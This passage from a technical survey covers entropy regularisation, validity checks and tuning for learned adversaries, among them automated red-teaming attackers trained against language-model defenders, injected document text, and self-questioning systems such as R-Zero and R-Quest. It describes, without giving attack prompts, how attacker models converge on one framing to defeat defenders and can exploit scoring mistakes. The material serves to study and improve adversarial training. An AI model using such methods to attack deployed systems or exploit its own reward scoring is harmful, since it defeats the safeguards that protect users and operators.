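Wallace and colleagues do not describe an entropy term for GPT-Red. Neither Tava nor Liu and colleagues used one, and Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an entropy term only against a fixed target. The effect of entropy regularisation on co-training is therefore unknown, whether with one defender or with many.

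Entropy regularisation could plausibly complement training the attacker against a variety of defenders. Which attacks score best depends on the defender, while an entropy term affects how strongly the attacker concentrates on those attacks. The term could therefore preserve some variety even when there is only one defender, or when a general attack works on all of them. It could also keep less successful strategies in use until a defender update makes them score higher.

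Tava's figures allow a rough estimate of the coefficient this would take. Suppose attacks with the common opening succeed 62% of the time and the others 52%, and the entropy term applies to the choice between these two groups. By the exponential form, a coefficient of 0.06 would give a split of about 85% to 15%, close to what Tava observed without any such term. Raising the coefficient to 0.25 would give a split of 60% to 40% and lower the attacker's average success rate only from about 60.5% to 58%.

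The usual entropy term applies to tokens, so it cannot target the attacker's choice of how to frame a request. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested OPEFO, an entropy-balancing method from other researchers, against GPT-4.1, the attacker's token entropy rose slightly, from 0.89 to 1.17, but the attacker still framed almost every request in the same way.

Too little exploration does not seem to have been the main problem in Tava's runs either. Against the learning defender, 12% to 17% of the attacks late in training, or roughly 180 to 260 per iteration, did not use the common opening. The attacker still produced alternatives, but the reward did not favour them. This suggests that using defenders with different weaknesses, or rewarding new strategies, would help more than a larger token-level entropy bonus. Bullwinkel and colleagues also suggest a varied pool of defenders for their own method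 but have not tested one.

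## Setting difficulty against fidelity in practice

Anyone who trains a learned adversary has to decide how widely to spread its output and how to keep that output valid. The table compares these choices across the earlier cases.

| Case | Adversary's output | Entropy device and value | What secures fidelity | Basis for the setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | A wrong answer from a list | Floor of $\log k$, with $k$ not stated | Lookup table of known facts | Not stated |
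| Dong and colleagues | A perturbation of an image | Entropy coefficient of 0.01 | Limit of 8/255 on each colour value | Sweep from 0 to 1 |
| Michel and colleagues (2021) | Weights for real sentences | KL penalty with weight 0.01 | Training on real examples only | Comparison of three values |
| Mediratta and colleagues | A maze or race track | Entropy coefficient of 0.01 to 0.1 | Regret as the reward | Scores on a few levels, including three test mazes |
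| Reddi and colleagues | A force on a robot | Mean temperature falling from 0.05 to 0.001 | Limit on force | Automatic schedule with a minimum return |
| Hong and colleagues | A prompt | Entropy coefficient of 0.01 and novelty rewards | KL weight of 0.001 and a gibberish penalty | Comparison of several values |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | A prompt | Bonus below 2.0 nats per token, with a maximum weight of 0.1 | Grades from GPT-4.1 | Trials of 0.1 and 0.15 |
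| Wallace and colleagues | Text inserted in a document | None described, but many defenders | Checks that zero the reward | – |

The value 0.01 appears in four rows, but it multiplies a different quantity in each. For Dong and colleagues that quantity is presumably an average over colour values, and for Michel and colleagues a divergence between distributions over whole labelled sentences. In the mazes it is the entropy of one choice among 169 cells, and for Hong and colleagues the log-probability of a prompt.

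### Why coefficients do not transfer

In the exponential form, $\lambda$ appears only as the divisor of the loss, so $\lambda$ must change by the same factor as the loss to leave the adversary's distribution unchanged. An adversary with rewards from 0 to 10 needs a coefficient ten times that of one with the same rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) point out in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* that reinforcement learning without an entropy term does not have this problem, because rescaling the rewards does not change the best behaviour. They also note that the size of the rewards changes during training as the learner improves, so a coefficient that suits the start of a run may not suit the end.

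Some learning methods rescale the rewards. GRPO, for example, divides them by their standard deviation within each group, so a group with rewards of 0.50 and 0.52 can produce the same advantages as a group with rewards of 0 and 1. If the entropy bonus is a separate term in the objective, the same coefficient then gives it as much weight relative to a reward difference of 0.02 as to a difference of 1.

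The size of the output space matters as well. Suppose one input has a loss 2 higher than all the others, which are equally easy, and the adversary should choose it half the time. With $N$ inputs this requires

$$\lambda = \frac{2}{\log(N-1)}.$$

The coefficient is 0.43 for 101 inputs, 0.19 for the 40,943 entities of WN18, and 0.009 for all 20-word prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000. An entropy target, such as an even choice among ten candidates, means the same thing at any loss scale, so it is easier to carry over to a new task than a coefficient.

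### Raising and lowering the coefficient automatically

Haarnoja and colleagues let the designer choose a minimum entropy $\bar H$ and leave the coefficient to the training process. For an adversary with a fixed model, the problem is to maximise the expected loss subject to $H(p) \ge \bar H$. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to solve

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\, \max_p \; \sum_i p_i L_i + \lambda\,\big(H(p) - \bar H\big).$$

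For any given $\lambda$, the inner problem is the familiar entropy-regularised objective, because $\lambda \bar H$ does not depend on $p$. The derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is $H(p) - \bar H$, and a descent step with step size $\eta_\lambda$ gives

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda - \eta_\lambda\big(H(p) - \bar H\big).$$

The coefficient therefore rises when entropy is below the target and falls when entropy is above it.

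Suppose the three inputs have losses of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.1, and the target entropy is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, the entropy of an even choice between two inputs. We start $\lambda$ at 0.1, set $\eta_\lambda$ to 1, and assume the adversary reaches its best distribution before each update.

1. The entropy is 0.582, which is 0.111 below the target, so $\lambda$ rises to 0.211.
2. The entropy is now 0.667, still 0.027 below the target, so $\lambda$ rises to 0.238.
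3. The model then trains, and all three losses halve. The entropy jumps to 0.737, which is 0.044 above the target, so $\lambda$ falls to 0.194.

Halving the losses makes $\lambda$ settle at about 0.16 instead of about 0.33, so the coefficient adjusts to the scale of the loss without retuning.

With a fixed coefficient of 0.1, the entropy would have risen from 0.58 to 0.66 when the losses halved. The adversary would have become less selective only because the model had improved.

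An entropy floor with a fixed weight can fail in a different way. With a weight of 0.1, a floor at $\log 2$ (about 0.69) leaves the entropy at 0.58, because the adversary gains more from concentrating on the hardest input than it loses to the penalty. The floor holds only if its weight is at least 0.33, the value the automatic method finds. Bose and colleagues, however, apply their floor to every context separately, whereas Haarnoja and colleagues constrain the average over contexts because they want a robot to act more randomly where the best action is unclear and more predictably where it is obvious. With an average target, an adversary could repeat one question on one topic and make up the entropy on another.

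A schedule changes the coefficient or the target over time. It suits a designer who wants broad coverage at first and harder inputs later, but a schedule fixed in advance does not respond to the model's performance. Reddi and colleagues addressed this by lowering the temperature only while the robot's return stayed above a threshold. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) combines a schedule with automatic adjustment, learning the coefficient while lowering the target entropy during training. It also updates $\log\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$, which keeps the coefficient positive.

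Haarnoja and colleagues compared automatic adjustment with a fixed coefficient tuned separately for each simulated robot task, using five runs per version. The automatic version worked well on every task, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the usual choice in modern versions of their algorithm. But those robots had no learning opponent, so the experiments don't test whether the update remains stable when a model and an adversary train together. Automatic adjustment also still requires choosing a target entropy. The common default, the negative of the number of action dimensions, applies to continuous actions such as forces. For a list of candidates, $\log k$ is a natural target. For text, a token-entropy target controls variety of wording and only weakly affects variety of ideas.

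Automatically adjusting the entropy coefficient does not improve fidelity, and raising the coefficient weakens the effect of any KL penalty. A designer can also set a limit $\kappa$ on the divergence from the reference distribution and adjust the penalty's weight with the same kind of update, raising the weight when the divergence exceeds $\kappa$ and lowering it otherwise.

### What each fidelity device lets through

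A hard limit works at any value of $\lambda$, but it doesn't exclude errors that already fall within it. A mislabelled image stays mislabelled after a tiny perturbation, real sentences may be mislabelled, and a generous limit on force can make a robot's task impossible.

A reference distribution discourages gibberish but not fluent mistakes, since an unanswerable question in plain English can be as probable under a language model as an answerable one. The adversary can also still produce gibberish if the loss on it is large enough.

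A validity check is more direct. *Absolute Zero* (2025), in which one language model both proposes and solves tasks, uses only coding tasks because running a program can verify both the task and the answer. The check still lets through anything it does not test, such as a program that runs correctly but from which the model learns nothing. Scoring invalid inputs at zero also discourages them only if valid inputs usually score higher. If the model solves every valid input and these also score zero, the adversary gets no more reward for valid inputs than for invalid ones.

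In the maze experiments, the adversary's reward is regret, which is zero for impossible levels but can stay positive for levels from which the agent fails to learn.

### A discriminator as a third player

The adversary can also learn what realistic inputs look like from a discriminator. Vandenhende, De Brabandere and colleagues (2019), in *A Three-Player GAN*, added a classifier to a GAN that generates images of traffic signs. The generator receives random noise and a class, such as a stop sign, and produces an image $x$ to go with the label $y$. The discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image and its label come from the real data. The generator then minimises

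$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 - D(x,y))\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[L_C(x,y)\big],$$

where $L_C$ is the classifier's loss. Here $\lambda$ is the weight on difficulty, not on entropy, and the method has no entropy term. The weight grows during training so that the generator can still find difficult images as the classifier improves. Its scale factor is 0.1, chosen so that realism has priority over difficulty.

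An ideal discriminator would output $p/(p+q)$, where $p$ is the density of the real data and $q$ is the density of the generated data. The ratio $p/q$ can be calculated from this output, so a discriminator can replace a reference distribution when there is no formula for the density of real images. In principle it also discourages collapse, because $q$ far exceeds $p$ wherever the generator concentrates its output, but in practice GANs often collapse.

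Vandenhende and colleagues trained the GAN first and then started the three-player game. The classifier's batches mixed real images with images from both the initial and the current generator, so that it would not forget examples that had been difficult earlier. The data were simulated pictures of 14 kinds of sign in clear, snowy, rainy and dark conditions, with 100 training images per class and condition.

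A classifier trained only on real images was 83.38% accurate. Adding images from the ordinary GAN gave 83.23%, and adding images from the three-player game gave 85.41%. When the classifier was trained only on generated images, accuracy was 77.08% with the ordinary GAN and 79.83% with the three-player game. The ordinary GAN's images did not help a classifier that already had real ones, which suggests that the three-player game's gain came from seeking difficult images. But the three-player classifier also saw images from more than one version of the generator, and with one figure per method it is unclear how much of the two-point gain is due to chance.

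In a simpler experiment, Vandenhende and colleagues drew points from two overlapping classes, and the generator learned to place its points in the overlap. These points are realistic, because real points of both classes occur there. But where the classes are equally common, no classifier can be right more than half the time. The discriminator cannot reject these points as unrealistic, since both labels are plausible, and the adversary keeps getting a high loss from examples on which the model cannot improve.

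### R-Zero: questions at the edge of the model's ability

Language models that write their own mathematics questions have neither a distance limit nor a stock of correct answers. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, trained two copies of one language model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. Because nobody supplies answers, the Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer serves as the label. Let $\hat p$ be the share of the ten answers that agree with this label. The Challenger's reward is

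$$r = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right| - \frac{|C|}{B}\right).$$

The reward peaks when half the answers agree. The last term penalises repetition. The method groups the $B$ questions in a batch by similarity of wording, and $|C|$ is the size of the question's group. With $\hat p = 0.5$, a question unlike any other in a batch of 128 scores 0.99, and one in a group of 32 similar questions scores 0.75. A question without the required formatting scores zero.

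After updating the Challenger, Huang and colleagues generated 8,000 questions and kept those on which three to seven of the ten answers agreed. They trained the Solver to give the majority answer to each, then repeated the process. Over three rounds, the average score of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1. It reached 47.4 without the filter and 45.8 without the repetition penalty, hardly more than the 45.0 it reached with questions from an untrained Challenger.

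R-Zero is not strictly a min-max game, because the Challenger does not maximise the Solver's loss. If agreement rises from 30% to 50%, the Solver does better and the Challenger's reward also rises, from 0.6 to 1 before the repetition penalty. Above 50% their objectives conflict, since a rise to 90% cuts the Challenger's reward to 0.2. Placing the peak at 50% discourages the Challenger from writing questions on which every answer is different, but it also makes the guarantees for min-max games, such as the $\lambda\log N$ bound, inapplicable.

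The reward also measures agreement rather than correctness. If half the answers to an unanswerable question are the same guess, the Challenger gets the full reward and the guess becomes the label. The filter discards questions on which eight or more answers agree, even though their labels are the most likely to be right.

Huang and colleagues measured the effect on label accuracy by comparing the labels with answers from stronger models. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The questions became harder over the same rounds. The Solver from the first round gave the same answer as GPT-4o on 59% of the first round's questions but only 47% of the third round's. A separate check with Google's Gemini, for the same size of model, also showed a decline but gave lower accuracies, at 71%, 56%, 49% and 42% over four rounds.

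The benchmark score fell in the fourth round. Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels were the main cause, because a smaller model began to decline when 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. They suggest that training on self-generated data also reduces variety.

### Repaired questions and a better check on repetition

*Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, tested both explanations. GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, judged samples of 200 questions from each round of R-Zero. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Only 27.6% of the fifth-round questions that passed the agreement filter were valid, so a filter intended partly as quality control was making the data worse.

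They then trained the same model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one version, and in the other GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired them, changing their difficulty as little as possible. The final benchmark average was 46.5 with the invalid questions and 49.9 with the repaired ones. This is much stronger evidence than a falling curve, because the two versions differ mainly in whether those 507 questions are valid.

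Repetition was also severe. Three types of question made up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round's filtered data. R-Zero's penalty missed much of this repetition because it groups questions by wording. It split the most common type among 22 groups, each small enough to receive only a small penalty.

Li and colleagues' R-Quest first trains the Solver to reply that a question is invalid when it finds a flaw. If the share $u of its replies that reject a question exceeds one half, the question-writer's reward is $\tfrac12 - u$, which is negative, so an invalid question scores worse than a valid one that is too easy. To test the remaining questions for novelty, a frozen copy of the original model compares each one with eight others from the batch, and the question scores zero if any of them asks for the same kind of task. A question that passes both checks gets R-Zero's reward for intermediate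 agreement, halved. If a share $p$ of the batch is of the same type, a question's chance of passing the novelty test is about $(1-p)^8$, which is 43% at $p = 0.1$ but only 6% at $p = 0.3$.

Over ten rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Zero's benchmark average fell to 34.6, below the untrained model's 46.2, while R-Quest reached 51.9. Without the validity check, the average eventually collapsed, but without the novelty test it declined only slightly and stayed above the untrained model. The validity check therefore mattered more than the novelty test in long runs. Comparing each question with 16 others instead of eight made the questions more varied but lowered benchmark scores in every round. Li and colleagues suggest that the stricter test also rejected harder versions of familiar problems.

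R-Quest has not solved the labelling problem. By the tenth round, only 55% of its majority answers to valid questions were right, compared with 2% for R-Zero. The method also depends on GPT-5.6 Sol at the start. To train the Solver to recognise invalid questions, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol mark questions generated by R-Zero as valid or invalid and answer the valid ones. The same model later judged whether R-Quest's questions were valid, but the benchmark scores do not depend on those judgements.

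Another follow-up, *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), also found that R-Zero's penalty misses repetition. The penalty kept falling during training even as the questions came to require more similar reasoning. GPT-4o judged 71% of R-Zero's new questions equivalent to earlier ones at first and 84% later. R-Diverse compares new questions with a memory of previous rounds, using embeddings of programs that solve the questions.

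A coefficient copied from another paper can have a different effect if the rewards are scaled differently. R-Diverse gives its repetition penalty a weight of 1, as R-Zero does, but its published difficulty reward peaks at 0.5 instead of 1, so repetition counts twice as much relative to difficulty as it does in R-Zero. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) also adopts R-Zero's weight of 1.

### A tuning procedure

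These results suggest logging four kinds of measurement after every round, on fresh samples and a fixed set of contexts:

- The adversary's entropy, both for each context and pooled over all contexts, together with the current coefficient.
- The spread of meanings, by embedding distance and by a language model's count of equivalent inputs. The count should include inputs from earlier rounds, because R-Zero's batch-level penalty missed repetition across rounds.
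- The share of invalid inputs before and after any filter, according to people or a model that plays no part in the reward. With 200 inputs, the standard error is at most about 3.5 percentage points.
- The adversary's success against the current model, saved copies of earlier models, and models not used in training.

R-Diverse gives an example of healthy results. The solver from the first round answered 55% of that round's questions correctly but only 41% of the fifth round's, so the questions had become harder. The solver from the fifth round answered 60.5% of the first round's questions correctly, so later training had not reduced its accuracy on them.

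The following steps put fidelity first, then variety, then difficulty. This order is a judgement, because none of the studies compares different orders. R-Quest gives it some support, since removing the validity check did more harm than removing the novelty test. A high success rate also means little when many inputs are invalid.

1. If the invalid share is rising, tighten the validity check before changing $\lambda$. The repaired-question experiment is direct evidence that invalid inputs harm training. If fidelity depends on a KL penalty, raise its weight. The exponential form supports that remedy only for inputs that the reference distribution makes improbable.

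2. If entropy and the spread of meanings are both falling, the adversary is collapsing. Raise the entropy target, or the coefficient if it is fixed. The experiments of Bose and colleagues and the sweep by Dong and colleagues support this. If the adversary has already collapsed, return to a saved copy from before the collapse. That advice is a judgement based on the softmax formula, under which rare inputs recover slowly.

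3. If entropy is steady but the spread of meanings is falling, the adversary is rewording the same few ideas. Reward new types of input instead of raising $\lambda$. The results of Bullwinkel and colleagues show how little a token-level bonus does here, and R-Quest shows that comparing types of task can help. How strict to be is a matter for trial, since R-Quest's stricter test lowered benchmark scores.

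4. If success against the current model is near zero, train a new adversary against a frozen copy of the model. If the new adversary succeeds, the old one is exhausted and should be replaced. If it fails too, the model may really be robust. Reddi and colleagues used this kind of test to measure robustness, but using it to decide when to replace an adversary is a judgement.

5. If the model fails on old inputs it had learned to handle, or the latest adversary does worse against earlier models than its predecessors did, suspect cycling. Mix old inputs into the model's training data. In R-Diverse, removing such a mixture lowered the benchmark average by 1.4 points. The best proportion is unknown, and R-Diverse's 30% is only a starting point.

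6. If the adversary beats the current model but not the held-out ones, read a sample of its successes. They may exploit a weakness peculiar to this model, which is worth repairing, or a mistake in the scoring. No coefficient can separate the two, and reading the inputs is a judgement about where to look first.

7. If inputs are valid and varied but rarely difficult, lower the entropy target. Dong and colleagues found that too large a coefficient reduced robustness. Halving the effective number of choices, which lowers the target by $\log 2$, is a reasonable first step, though no experiment establishes that size.

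8. If the adversary nearly always succeeds and the model has stopped improving, make the task easier by tightening the hard limit or rewarding intermediate difficulty. Pinto and colleagues' warning about overly strong adversaries supports this. An agreement rate near 50% is a plausible target for self-written questions, but R-Zero and its successors did not compare it with other targets.

Each comparison should change only one setting and be repeated with several random seeds. The maze experiments changed two settings at once by giving the entropy bonus to both the designer and the agents.
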